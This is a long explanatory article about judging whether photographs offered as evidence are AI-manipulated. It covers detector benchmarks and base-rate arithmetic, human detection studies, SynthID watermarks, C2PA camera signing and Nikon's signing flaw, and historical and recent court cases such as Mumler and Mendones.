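Most of these tests use pictures that researchers found convenient. *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, by McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, instead uses the kinds of photographs people submit in legal disputes. Its CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus (2026) contains 720 authentic and 785 manipulated images from security cameras, dashboard cameras and ordinary snapshots.

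The manipulated images fall into three tiers. In 349 of them, an AI tool changed the conditions of a real scene, such as the weather, the time of day or the size of a crowd. Another 301 have one important element edited, for example a person added to a security frame, a traffic light changed to another colour, or damage removed from an object. The remaining 135 were fabricated without a source photograph. Most of the images came from GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Adobe Firefly 5, with simple instructions that an untrained person might type. A small extra set came from people who refined their edits by hand in Photoshop and ChatGPT.

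McConvey and colleagues ran four freely available detectors on the whole corpus, with no extra training and with each detector's normal settings.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 47% | 22% | 0.674 |
| UnivFD | 34% | 17% | 0.643 |
| DRCT | 24% | 14% | 0.621 |
| CNNSpot | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.639 |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated picture a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic one, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. D3's 0.674 means that it ranked such a pair correctly about two times in three. ROC-AUC does not depend on the score a detector requires before it flags a picture, so it doesn't show how many manipulated pictures the detector will flag. CNNSpot ranked pictures about as well as UnivFD did, but its normal threshold was so strict that it flagged almost nothing.

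D3 did best on snapshots (0.78) and worst on dashcam images (0.55), where it was barely better than guessing. It completely missed the hand-refined Photoshop edits, giving them extremely low manipulation scores, including one of 0.04.

There are newer detectors than these (CNNSpot dates from 2020 and UnivFD from 2023), so D3's result does not show the limit of what software can do. DRCT's result does seem typical, though. Other researchers tested it on a separate collection of pictures that had circulated online and measured 30 per cent recall and the same 14 per cent false positive rate.

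### What a flag is worth

Suppose a court or an insurer receives 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are altered, and runs D3 on all of them. With 47 per cent recall, it flags about 23 of the 50. With a false positive rate of 22.4 per cent, it also flags about 213 of the 950 genuine ones. Only about one in ten of the 236 flagged photographs is altered.

A clean result is weak evidence too. Of the 764 pictures that D3 does not flag, about 27 are altered, so passing the test lowers the chance that a picture is altered only from 5 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

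Jia and colleagues give the general formula. If a share π of all pictures is fake, then the share of flags that are correct is

π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

They apply it to a much better detector, with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If one picture in a hundred is fake, only about 48 per cent of the pictures it flags are actually fake. When fakes are rare, small changes in the false positive rate therefore matter more than large changes in recall.

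The 5 per cent is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure. It would be higher among pictures that someone already has good reason to doubt. If half of the disputed exhibits were altered, about 68 per cent of D3's flags would be right. The detector would be no better in that case, but more of the pictures it checked would be altered. D3 is about twice as likely to flag an altered picture as a genuine one, so a flag roughly doubles the odds of alteration, whatever they were before.

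### Detectors on pictures that really circulated

DRCT caught 30 per cent of the fakes in *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, mostly alongside news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. People checked the evidence for each label, such as a creator's admission or a comparison with the original photograph. One of the pictures is an example of hybrid evidence. According to the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, somebody submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard, but the two parked vehicles in the way had been removed only from the photograph.

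The ten detectors that work purely from visual traces caught 28 per cent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the genuine photographs. All ten did worse on this test than their average on eight earlier ones. One detector's accuracy, averaged over real and fake pictures, was 95 per cent on the earlier tests and 61 per cent on this one. At least three-quarters of the 24 systems tested missed the same 37 per cent of fakes, so taking a vote among several detectors would not have helped much with those.

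Earlier tests may have been easier partly by accident. Pandey found that in Chameleon, a popular collection of realistic fakes, every real photograph is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is. A program could score almost perfectly by checking only the width.

General-purpose AI models did much better than the specialised detectors. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the genuine photographs. Among the same 1,000 exhibits, it would flag 30 fakes and about 15 genuine photographs, so two flags in three would be right instead of one in ten. This is the strongest evidence that software has become more useful since the CIFAR test.

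But these models partly rely on information about the event. When given a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi K3 pointed out that the sign had survived the wildfire, and also identified odd letters and flames. Models have no such information about most private matters, such as whether a particular car had a dent on a given day. The models also did better with captions and other text around a picture. On 126 fakes that came with parts of a social media post, GPT-5.6 detected 62 per cent when given the post and 34 per cent when given only the picture.

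Local edits were still a problem. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edits, and most detectors correctly accepted the original but also accepted the edited version. The collection also includes only pictures whose origin someone has documented, so it can't be used to measure recall on fakes that have fooled everyone.

### After rephotographing

Rephotographing a picture damages the old traces and adds new ones, because the second camera leaves its own sensor noise across the whole image. A sensor-noise test would then correctly detect an unbroken pattern from a real camera, but this shows only that the camera took a photograph of something.

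Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on detectors in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. To build their collection, RRDataset, they started with 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated pictures and made a copy of each by scanning a print, photographing a print, or photographing a screen or a projection. The table shows the share of generated and real pictures that some of the 27 systems they tested identified correctly.

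| System | Generated, original file | Generated, rephotographed or scanned | Real, original file | Real, rephotographed or scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNF | 91% | 0.05% | 99% | 100% |
| DIRE | 90% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| SAFE | 98% | 2% | 88% | 99% |
| DRCT | 94% | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| AIDE | 79% | 76% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 69% | 93% | 77% |

DNF, DIRE and SAFE labelled nearly everything real. The first two check how well an image generator can reconstruct a picture, which depends on fine detail that a second camera doesn't preserve. AIDE's performance dropped very little, probably because it also analyses what the picture shows. Yet it caught only 21 per cent of the circulating fakes in Yu and colleagues' test, so a detector that still works after a second camera may not be useful in practice.

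GPT-4o made a different and in some ways more worrying mistake: it wrongly called 7 per cent of the real pictures AI-generated when given the original files, and 23 per cent after they were rephotographed or scanned. Many genuine old photographs exist online only as scans of prints, so scanning alone could lead to false accusations against their owners.

Jia and colleagues reprint many of these numbers in their 2026 review. There, the established frequency and reconstruction methods identify between 0.1 and 46.3 per cent of the rephotographed fakes. The reprinted numbers come from the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm the result. The review's table compares each detector's overall accuracy, on real and fake pictures of every kind, with its accuracy on rephotographed fakes alone. As a result, DIRE appears to drop from 79 to 1 per cent, when the like-for-like drop is from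 90 to 1.

Sharing a picture repeatedly can impair detection in a similar way. Li and colleagues sent pictures through messaging and social media services between two and six times, and SAFE's recall fell from 98 to 1 per cent. DIRE and DNF, which failed on rephotographed pictures, barely changed. All of these pictures were either wholly real or wholly generated. A rephotographed local edit would presumably be even harder to detect, because it leaves a smaller trace to begin with.

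### How well people do

People are only a little better than chance at spotting AI pictures. Roca and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62 per cent were correct.

Li and colleagues tested 192 people in a quiet room with a good screen and no time limit. For scenes of everyday life, participants recognised 65 per cent of the generated pictures when they saw the original files, and 42 per cent when the pictures had been rephotographed or scanned. For war, disasters, politics and similar subjects, the figures fell to 46 per cent and 29 per cent. Participants did better with real pictures, which they usually identified correctly. Most said afterwards that when they couldn't decide, they tended to assume that a picture was AI-generated. Their answers suggest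 that they tended to assume it was real, or that they were seldom unsure about the pictures they got wrong.

After seeing two examples of each kind of picture, the everyday group recognised 63 per cent of the rephotographed fakes, up from 42 per cent. The other group improved from 29 to 38 per cent, but still missed most of the fakes on subjects where a false picture could do the most harm.

People also find local edits difficult to spot. In Nebioglu and colleagues' study, 153 people flagged 64 per cent of edited photographs when the decoder had redrawn the surroundings, and 56 per cent when the surroundings were original. The drop came mostly from pictures of faces, where a redrawn eye or mouth outside the edited area is easy to notice. The same people wrongly flagged 28 per cent of genuine photographs, so they were twice as likely to flag an edited picture as a real one, which is better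 than the researchers' description of 56 per cent as close to guessing. D3 had almost exactly the same ratio on the CIFAR corpus, although the pictures were different. If 50 of 1,000 exhibits were altered, people would also be right about roughly one in ten of the exhibits they flagged.

The bloggers of 2006 did better than this, partly because there were so many of them. If one viewer in twenty notices a fault, a hundred viewers will almost certainly include someone who does. But a crowd also makes more false accusations. If each viewer has a 28 per cent chance of doubting a genuine photograph, and they judge independently, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one person in a group of ten will doubt it. Johnson's accusation stood out because he pointed to particular shapes in the smoke that anyone could compare. In the same week, an editorial writer at The Wall Street Journal concluded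 from a single Associated Press photograph that a man shown among the dead in Lebanon was pretending. Other frames from the sequence showed that the man was dead, and the writer admitted his mistake.

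## Do marked materials, watermarks and signed files prove where a picture came from?

A detector looks for traces that a faker left by accident, and copying a picture often destroys them. Someone who expects a fake can instead mark the photographic material beforehand and check for the mark afterwards. Harry Price did this in 1922 to catch a man who claimed to photograph ghosts.

### Harry Price and the missing lions

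William Hope, a medium from Crewe, took portraits in which dead people appeared beside the sitter. Doyle and the chemist William Crookes endorsed him. Price, a conjurer who investigated mediums, suspected that Hope swapped the sitter's blank plates for plates that already had a ghost on them. *Photographic plates and spirit fakes* (Sera-Shriar, 2022) reconstructs Price's test of Hope from Price's account and the reply of Hope's defenders.

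In January 1922 Price ordered six Imperial Dry Plate Company plates, one of Hope's two preferred brands. The company used X-rays to mark each plate with its trademark, a lion, which would appear only during developing. Imperial called the method "quite infallible".

On 24 February Price took the unopened box to the British College of Psychic Science in London, with another conjurer, James Seymour, as a witness. Hope handed over his dark-slide, the light-tight holder that carries the plates into the camera, and Price secretly pricked its frame with a device on his thumb. In the darkroom Price loaded two plates. He says that Hope then half turned away, put the holder to his breast pocket and took it out again. When Price next looked, the prick marks had gone. Price counted to nineteen during the first exposure, far too long for the fast plates he had brought, and the plates developed slowly.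 A woman's figure appeared beside Price on the second plate, and no lion appeared on either.

The missing lions showed that Hope had not developed the plates that Imperial marked, but not who had switched them. James Hewat McKenzie, the college's president, blamed Price. McKenzie inspected the box in November and decided that somebody had disturbed its label, and Imperial agreed that one end seemed to have been unstuck and folded back. If Price had put ordinary plates in the box before the sitting, no lion could have appeared whatever Hope did. Sera-Shriar points out that nobody had recorded the label's earlier condition, and that anyone, including Hope's supporters, could have disturbed it in the months after the sitting.

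Price's evidence had other gaps. Seymour was outside the darkroom during the alleged swap. Four undeveloped plates, probably the unused ones from the box, reached the Society for Psychical Research in an anonymous parcel eight days later. Nobody could say where they had been in the meantime, so lions on them would not have been good evidence that the box was sound.

McKenzie's theory doesn't explain the ghost, though, because if Price had brought ordinary blanks, Hope would still have needed another way to get a woman onto one of them. A switch by Hope accounts for the ghost, the slow plates and the missing lions. Doyle, in *The Case for Spirit Photography*, called the accusation "entirely unfounded", while Sera-Shriar thinks Hope was almost certainly a fraud but that Price's evidence was "hardly watertight". Its weakness was the question of who had looked after the box, much more than the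 lions.

Hope also invited Price to initial the plates, a precaution that some sitters insisted on. He made the offer after the alleged swap. If Price was right about the swap, his initials would have gone onto Hope's plates and later made them look like his own, because a mark can be evidence only of what happens after someone applies it.

### The marked plates at Cottingley

Edward Gardner tried the same kind of control in 1920 with plates that Illingworth had marked for the Cottingley girls. The National Science and Media Museum describes the marks as a way to detect tampering. Gardner wrote that Illingworth's manager could certify that all three new negatives were on the firm's plates.

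The marks on the plates made it much less likely that a professional faker had supplied the girls with finished plates to hand back. But Elsie and Frances had no reason to switch plates, because they were photographing paper fairies. A double exposure, which is how Elsie said they made the fairy bower, would also have passed, because exposing a marked plate twice doesn't remove the mark.

Both controls tested only whether the returned plate was the one supplied. Price could learn something from a missing mark because he knew, or at least believed, that every plate in his box had one. Nobody can assume that every AI-generated picture has a mark, so a missing mark doesn't rule out AI generation.

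### How an invisible watermark works

With an AI watermark, the company marks the generated material, so finding the mark is evidence of AI generation. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to make tiny changes to pixels throughout a picture and another, trained to detect those changes, to find them even after someone has resized, recoloured or compressed the picture. Training produces the pattern, so it has no simple description, but a cruder scheme shows how a program can find a mark that nobody can see.

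Suppose a company watermarks a picture 512 pixels square using a secret list that randomly assigns plus or minus one to each pixel. It brightens the plus pixels by one unit out of 255 and darkens the minus pixels by one. To check for the watermark, a program multiplies each pixel's brightness by its secret sign and adds up the results. Without the watermark, the positive and negative values mostly cancel. If brightness varies by about 20 units around its average, the total is typically about 20 × √262,144, or 10,240, away from zero. The watermark adds one unit for each of the 262,144 pixels, which raises the total by 25.6 times that distance. If the program flags totals above 3.1 times 10,240, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in a thousand.

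| What the program checks | Signal, in multiples of the usual stray |
|---|---|
| The whole marked picture | 25.6 |
| A quarter of it, after cropping | 12.8 |
| A marked patch 128 pixels square, on its own | 6.4 |
| The same patch inside an unmarked photograph | 1.6 |

The program would miss the patch in the last row, but it would find it if an examiner cropped the image to that patch first. Real detectors are more sophisticated, and they also have to work out where a cropped piece came from. When only part of a photograph looks suspicious, it still makes sense to check that part separately as well as the whole.

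That advice applies to a local edit pasted into an untouched original. Regenerating the whole image causes the opposite problem, because the mark then covers the real parts too. Nguyen and colleagues note that pictures edited with Google's Nano-Banana carry SynthID even if the user only asked for a sharper version of a genuine photograph. The checker can correctly report that an AI tool processed the picture without showing what the tool changed.

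### Fact-checkers and the OpenAI watermark

OpenAI had attached signed records to its pictures since 2024, but taking a screenshot or uploading the file often removed them. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 19 May 2026) announced that pictures from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's programming interface would also carry the SynthID watermark. OpenAI also opened a public page for checking pictures, and in July it extended both the watermark and the checker to audio. Pictures made with ChatGPT in 2025 will therefore normally have no SynthID watermark.

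Fact-checkers soon used the new signal on hybrid evidence. On 22 August a car travelling the wrong way on the A66 near Middlesbrough, in England, killed two police officers, Tom Clough and Matthew Blades. Tributes on social media included supposed portraits of them. *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online*, by the British charity Full Fact, reports that the graphic carried the watermark, that the faces didn't match the photographs released by the police, and that Cleveland Police confirmed the portraits were fake. The police could tell whether the portraits showed the two men, which a watermark can't do.

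In September an account on X posted photographs supposedly showing Melania Trump and Caitlyn Jenner side by side, to argue that they looked alike. Lead Stories' *FAKE Caitlyn Jenner Image Used In Melania Trump Comparison* (2026) reports that the two halves needed different methods to check them. The Jenner half contained OpenAI's watermark, and a reverse image search turned up only social media posts.

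The first search for the Trump half did not find the original, but some results showed more of Donald Trump's face beside hers, and these led the fact-checkers to a Reuters photograph from a prayer service in January 2025. They laid the two pictures over each other in Photoshop and found that the copy was cropped, slightly blurred and more colourful, with no significant change to her face. A watermark check alone could have exposed the Jenner half but could not have confirmed that the Trump half was genuine.

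On 2 December Lead Stories investigated a picture of a veiled airport security agent scanning a passenger in the United States. OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark, and Hive Moderation's detector gave a score of 99.2 per cent (*FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport*, 2026). A sign in the picture also read "Welcome to United States of America". The watermark was the most useful of these clues because it identifies the company whose tools made the picture, while a detector score gives only a likelihood.

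### How well watermarks survive

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its watermark against 30 common changes to a picture, including changes to colour, noise and quality. The company set the detection threshold so that the program would wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a thousand, averaged over the most damaging versions of those changes. These are the developer's own tests, and a review of many watermarks by Jia and colleagues reports only how widely Google uses SynthID, so independent figures have to come from other systems.

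*Where is the Watermark?* (2025) tests how well a block-by-block search finds the mark in cropped pictures. The search found more than 90 per cent of marks when up to 30 per cent of the picture was missing, and between 76 and 91 per cent when half was missing, with a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent. It worked better on larger pictures, as the arithmetic above suggests. These results also come from the method's inventors.

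Jia and colleagues reprint results from W-Bench, a test in which researchers watermarked pictures and then edited them with AI. The table shows how often a program still detected the watermark, at a false alarm rate of one per thousand unmarked pictures.

| Watermark | A model redrew the picture | Whole picture edited | One part edited | Turned into video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE-R | 99.8% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 36.3% |
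| StegaStamp | 91.6% | 78.7% | 99.0% | 30.9% |
| TrustMark | 21.7% | 69.0% | 68.2% | 39.6% |
| RivaGAN | 11.3% | 14.8% | 45.6% | 3.2% |

VINE's developers also built the test, which is a reason for some caution about its lead, but they did not make the other three. A watermark that survives a local edit can still disappear when a model redraws the whole picture. WAM, another watermark, showed a similar pattern. Its chance of detection was 96 to 98 per cent after ordinary distortions, but only 56 to 63 per cent after a model had redrawn the picture with the same content. Someone who makes a fake with ChatGPT may therefore be able to remove the watermark by running the picture through an image model on their own computer, though these figures don't measure how often that would work on SynthID.

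OpenAI lists compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the things that can degrade its watermark. Its checker also can't recognise pictures from other companies' tools, and people who run open models themselves can leave out the watermark. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a picture wasn't made with AI.

A watermark check can show that a picture passed through an AI tool, but it is weaker evidence of whether the picture is fake. In an invented example, an editor checks 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fakes. Sixty of the fakes came from AI tools whose watermark the checker can read, and nine in ten of those watermarks survive, so the checker finds 54. Of the 900 genuine photographs, 45 went through the same tools for a harmless clean-up. The checker flags about 40 of those, and wrongly flags perhaps one picture that has no watermark. Of the 95 flagged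 pictures, 94 did pass through an AI tool, but only 54 are fakes. Of the 905 others, 46 are fakes, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fake only from 10 per cent to about 5.

A forger can also put a mark where it doesn't belong. Jia and colleagues cite an audit in which a single marked picture was sometimes enough to copy the watermark of one type of generator. Anyone embarrassed by a genuine photograph can get a mark added to it without technical skill, by uploading it to ChatGPT, asking for a trivial change and circulating the result. The checker will then correctly find OpenAI's mark. The best rebuttal is an earlier copy, which is also how the fact-checkers confirmed the Trump photograph. Even a positive result is worth testing again, since SynthID produced contradictory results for the White House picture of Levy Armstrong.

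### How a camera signs a photograph

Signed files are closer to what Price and Gardner did, because the mark goes onto the recording material. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. A signed photograph goes through these steps.

1. The camera stores a secret number, called a private key. A certificate from the manufacturer or another authority vouches for the matching public key, which anyone may see.
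2. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera runs the image data through a hash function, which reduces the data to a short number. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number.
3. The camera writes a record containing this number, the time and the device. It signs the record with the private key and stores it in the file.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds a record of each change, with a new hash and its own signature, and keeps a link to the first record.
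5. A checker recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the public key and looks up whether a trusted authority issued the certificate and still stands by it.

A small example of RSA, one signing method, shows why the secret key matters. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the picture's hash is 4. The camera multiplies seven fours together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as its signature. The checker multiplies three sixteens together to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody alters the picture and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long.

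The check therefore reveals any change made without a proper record, but it can't reveal that somebody has removed the whole record, because the picture then looks like any other unsigned file. A valid signature also doesn't mean that a camera took the picture. OpenAI signs its generated pictures under the same standard, so a viewer has to read the record.

### Which cameras and phones can sign

Few cameras sign pictures by default. Sony's system was limited to news organisations until 2 December 2026, when individual photographers became able to buy it. A licence costs $24.99 a year. *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* (Stout) lists ten compatible models, including the Alpha 1 II, the Alpha 7 IV and the FX3. Leica builds signing into several cameras, and Canon launched a system for news organisations in May 2026. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but haven't released anything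 that uses it. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs photographs taken with its own camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phone adds a signed record to pictures that its AI tools have edited.

Most genuine photographs are therefore unsigned, and a missing signature is no reason to doubt one. But if a news agency required all its photographers to sign their files, an unsigned picture from one of them would be like a plate without a lion, and the agency could reasonably ask what had happened to it.

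### Nikon's signed fakes

Nikon introduced its Authenticity Service on 27 August 2025, with new software for the Z6III camera. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. Its multiple-exposure mode let a user choose an existing file as the first exposure, then combined that file with a second exposure and signed the result. Double exposure, which Snelling had looked for on the Cottingley plates, could now be used to get a genuine signature on a fake.

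Nikon's own account is milder than the headlines. In an email that Horshack shared, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the company wrote that it had confirmed "a technical issue" on 4 September, had temporarily suspended the service and would stop issuing new certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon confirmed it would revoke the certificates already issued, though the headline implies it had already done so. Stopping new certificates only limits future signatures, while revoking old ones also undermines honest photographs signed in those first weeks.

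Switching off a verification service or withdrawing certificates won't stop falsely signed pictures from being accepted unless other checking sites also reject the pictures. Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, but other sites still accepted the falsely signed pictures, according to heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*. Nikon's service had still not returned in December 2026. A site that doesn't look up withdrawn certificates will go on approving the fakes.

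Imperial had also called its lion marks infallible. Price's critics argued about a paper label, but Nikon's fault was inside the camera, where a viewer could not see it. A signature is therefore only as reliable as the software that controls what gets signed. In an important case, an examiner should ask which camera model and software version produced the signature, and whether anyone has since reported a flaw in them.

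### Signed photographs of props and screens

Even a perfect signature can authenticate only the recording. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that its reports verify how a photograph was made, but not "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

Sony tries to detect one obvious trick, photographing a generated picture on a screen or in print. The camera records depth information at the moment of exposure, and Sony uses it to judge whether the subject was three-dimensional. Stout notes that this check is sometimes inconclusive. When it gives a result, it should catch a simple photograph of a monitor, which a signature alone would not.

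The Cottingley fairies would probably have passed a depth check, because the scene around the paper figures had plenty of depth. A generated fairy printed on card and pinned to a real bush would probably pass too. Ed Walters's foam model would have passed even more easily, since it was a solid object.

If the printed fairy came from ChatGPT, some of OpenAI's watermark might survive in the photograph. The examiner would then find a valid camera signature and a sign of an AI tool in the same file, and both could be correct. Jia and colleagues regard this kind of disagreement as a concrete reason to investigate, and here it would suggest looking closely at the flat object on the bush.

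Signatures are more useful against false captions if the record includes a time and place. Frederick Cook's photograph was unaltered, so a signature would have verified it. But if his camera had recorded its position, the record would have shown that he was about twenty miles from the summit he claimed to have reached. A recorded position is only as reliable as the device that supplied it, and people can fake satellite positioning signals. Photographers can also leave some items out of a Sony report, so an omitted detail may be worth asking about.

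A signed record can also establish which version of a picture came first. If the photographer's camera signed the original when it took the picture, a forger can't produce a rival version with an equally valid signature without breaking the camera's security. In the Levy Armstrong case, a signed camera original would have shown directly that the photograph without tears came first.

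## How have courts dealt with photographs that may be fake?

A signed original would settle many arguments over which version of a picture came first, but few of the photographs that reach a court have one, so judges must rely on the evidence the two sides present. They must also decide which side has to prove what, and that decision can matter more than anything in the picture. This was already clear in 1869, when New York City prosecuted the spirit photographer William Mumler.

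### The case against William Mumler

In the early 1860s Mumler, a jewellery engraver in Boston, began selling portraits that appeared to show ghosts. He later worked from a studio on Broadway in New York and charged ten dollars a portrait, far more than the usual price. In the spring of 1869, after a newspaper complained to the mayor, the city's chief marshal, Joseph Tooker, sat for Mumler under a false name. A dim figure appeared in the portrait. The studio told Tooker it was his dead father-in-law, but he saw no likeness and arrested Mumler.

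The city accused Mumler of swindling the public. At a preliminary hearing, Justice Joseph Dowling had to decide only whether the evidence justified sending the case to a grand jury.

The prosecutor, Elbridge Gerry, called photographers who described several ways to make a "spirit". A photographer could hide a glass picture of the ghost in the plate holder, so that light passed through it onto the fresh plate. He could reuse a badly cleaned plate that still held an earlier portrait, or have an assistant in white stand behind the sitter for a few seconds. He could also print the portrait from two negatives.

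The showman P. T. Barnum, who had already written about Mumler in a book on humbugs, gave the best demonstration. He asked Abraham Bogardus, a well-known New York photographer, for a portrait with a spirit in it, and Bogardus made one that included the late Abraham Lincoln. Barnum told the court that he had examined the glass plate beforehand and found nothing on it, and that he had felt no spiritual presence.

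Mumler's customers testified for him. Charles Livermore, a banker, recognised his dead wife in Mumler's pictures. John Edmonds, a former judge of the state's supreme court, also testified for Mumler, as did photographers who had watched him work. Jeremiah Gurney, one of the best-known portraitists in the city, had noticed nothing unusual except that Mumler kept a hand on the camera.

Barnum's portrait was a good answer to Gurney because it showed that a man could watch the whole process and still miss the trick. But Bogardus had made the portrait, so it did not show whether Mumler had faked his own photographs, which was the question Dowling had to decide. Dowling said he might well believe Mumler had practised deception, but the prosecution had not proved it, so he released Mumler.

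The judge was probably right to discharge Mumler on this evidence, though Mumler was almost certainly a fraud. Gerry's witnesses had described four ways to fake such a picture, but had not shown that Mumler used any of them. The prosecution needed evidence that tied one method to one of his plates, such as a marked plate that came back without its mark, or a glass picture of a ghost found in his cupboard. Identifying the person whose picture he had used as a ghost would also have been enough. Spiritualists in Boston had done this several years earlier, when they recognised one of his "spirits" as a living person who had sat for him.

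### The witness behind the photograph

At the time of Mumler's hearing, American judges had not settled what kind of evidence a photograph was. Jennifer Mnookin, a legal scholar, traces the argument in *The Image of Truth* (1998). Some lawyers held that a photograph was better than any witness because sunlight drew it, while a witness could forget or lie. Others replied that a person chose the lens, the angle and the moment, and could cheat at every step, and they could draw plenty of support from Mumler's case.

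According to Mnookin, courts got around the problem by treating photographs like the maps that surveyors were already allowed to use to explain their testimony. A witness who knew the scene swore that the picture was a fair likeness, and the picture then illustrated what the witness said. The jury was supposed to rely on the witness, whom the other side could cross-examine, but Mnookin points out that jurors tended to treat a photograph of a wound, for example, as proof in its own right rather than as a kind of sketch.

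This arrangement works quite well against false captions, because a witness has to swear to the caption. If Frederick Cook had taken his summit photograph to court, he or Edward Barrill would have had to testify about where Cook took it, and a lawyer could have asked about the higher peak in the corner. The arrangement is much less effective when the witness is a good liar, and it doesn't help when the witness has been fooled.

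The analogy later fit security cameras poorly, because they may record a robbery that nobody saw. Courts therefore also accept evidence about how the camera works and who kept the recording. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs authenticity in US federal courts, allows both kinds of evidence. As Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is what that party says it is. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules.

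### The Mendones exhibits

Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, were suing the property company Cushman & Wakefield in a California state court. In March 2025 they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide the case in their favour without a trial, and filed exhibits in support. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), she suspected that AI had created or altered nine of them.

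Two of the exhibits, 6A and 6C, were videos in which a witness named Geri Haas appeared to give testimony. In both, the face showed little expression, the footage looped, and the mouth didn't match the words. Each of these flaws could have had an innocent cause, such as a bad connection or a nervous witness. But the plaintiffs had also filed exhibit 36, a video that seemed to show Haas in a real conversation. Kolakowski compared the accents, pauses, gestures and word choice, and concluded that the figures in 6A and 6C only resembled the woman in 36.

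This comparison was much better evidence than Bogardus's Lincoln, because it concerned the disputed recordings themselves. It also didn't depend on knowing how they were made. If the woman in the video was not Haas, Haas had not given that testimony, whether the plaintiffs had used an AI tool or hired an actress. The comparison did rely on exhibit 36 being genuine. The judge accepted it because it looked genuine, and nobody seems to have tested it. Still, the plaintiffs had filed exhibit 36 themselves, and a fake would hardly have helped them.

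Exhibit 7, a picture from a doorbell camera, mixed the real and the false. The background was black and white but the man in front of it was in colour, so the judge found that somebody had added him to the picture. She did not say whether he was generated by AI or cut out of another photograph.

Two more exhibits showed group chats that the plaintiffs said came from Instagram and Zoom. Berman, a lawyer who quotes the order at length, reports that both seemed to the judge to have the same menu bar. Some of the files also contained unusual metadata, including a copyright claim, which the judge suspected someone had added later.

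At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones mentioned that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or out of reach. On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits under oath and to explain why she should not end their case. She found the answers unconvincing and issued a provisional ruling against them. They contested it, so she set a hearing for 9 September. They did not attend, and she dismissed the case for good.

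The judge had practical reasons for dismissing the case. She thought striking out only the false exhibits would be too weak a penalty, because other fakes might get past the court and the defendants. She still suspected four more exhibits and wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. She declined to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution, which she called too severe and not much of a remedy. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes her hope that dismissal would send other litigants an "appropriately chilling message".

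The plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved that AI made the video. The court refused on 6 November, according to Futurism's *Burden of Spoof*. The plaintiffs' argument was essentially Mumler's defence, but it fit this case poorly. No rule required the judge to name the software, and Maridol Mendones had already declared, in her answers to the July order, that AI was used in all the videos in exhibits 6A to 6D.

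### What an old phone can prove

That declaration came with the excuse that Haas had supplied the testimonial. The judge rejected the excuse because the metadata, if right, showed that an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had recorded exhibit 6A. Apple's AI features, known as Apple Intelligence, need iOS 18 and an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, so she didn't believe the explanation for why the woman in the video looked robotic.

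The phone's age is a fair reply if the excuse was that Haas's phone had put the AI into the video, but it doesn't show where the video came from. An old phone can open a website that runs the AI on a company's own computers. It can also film a screen playing a generated video, and the new file will then carry true metadata naming an old iPhone. Or somebody can make the video on a laptop and copy the metadata from another recording, which takes one free program and a few minutes. The judge herself suspected that someone had added metadata to these files, so she had reason to distrust the entry she relied on.

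Berman compares this with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a New York case in which a woman submitted harassing text messages that she said had appeared on her iPhone 5. A defence expert proved that the phone's software could not display one of the emoji in them. The New York argument is far stronger, though Berman treats the two as the same. The woman claimed that her phone had displayed the messages, so proof that it could not have done so contradicted her account. A video, however, can arrive on a phone or pass through it after being made on a different machine.

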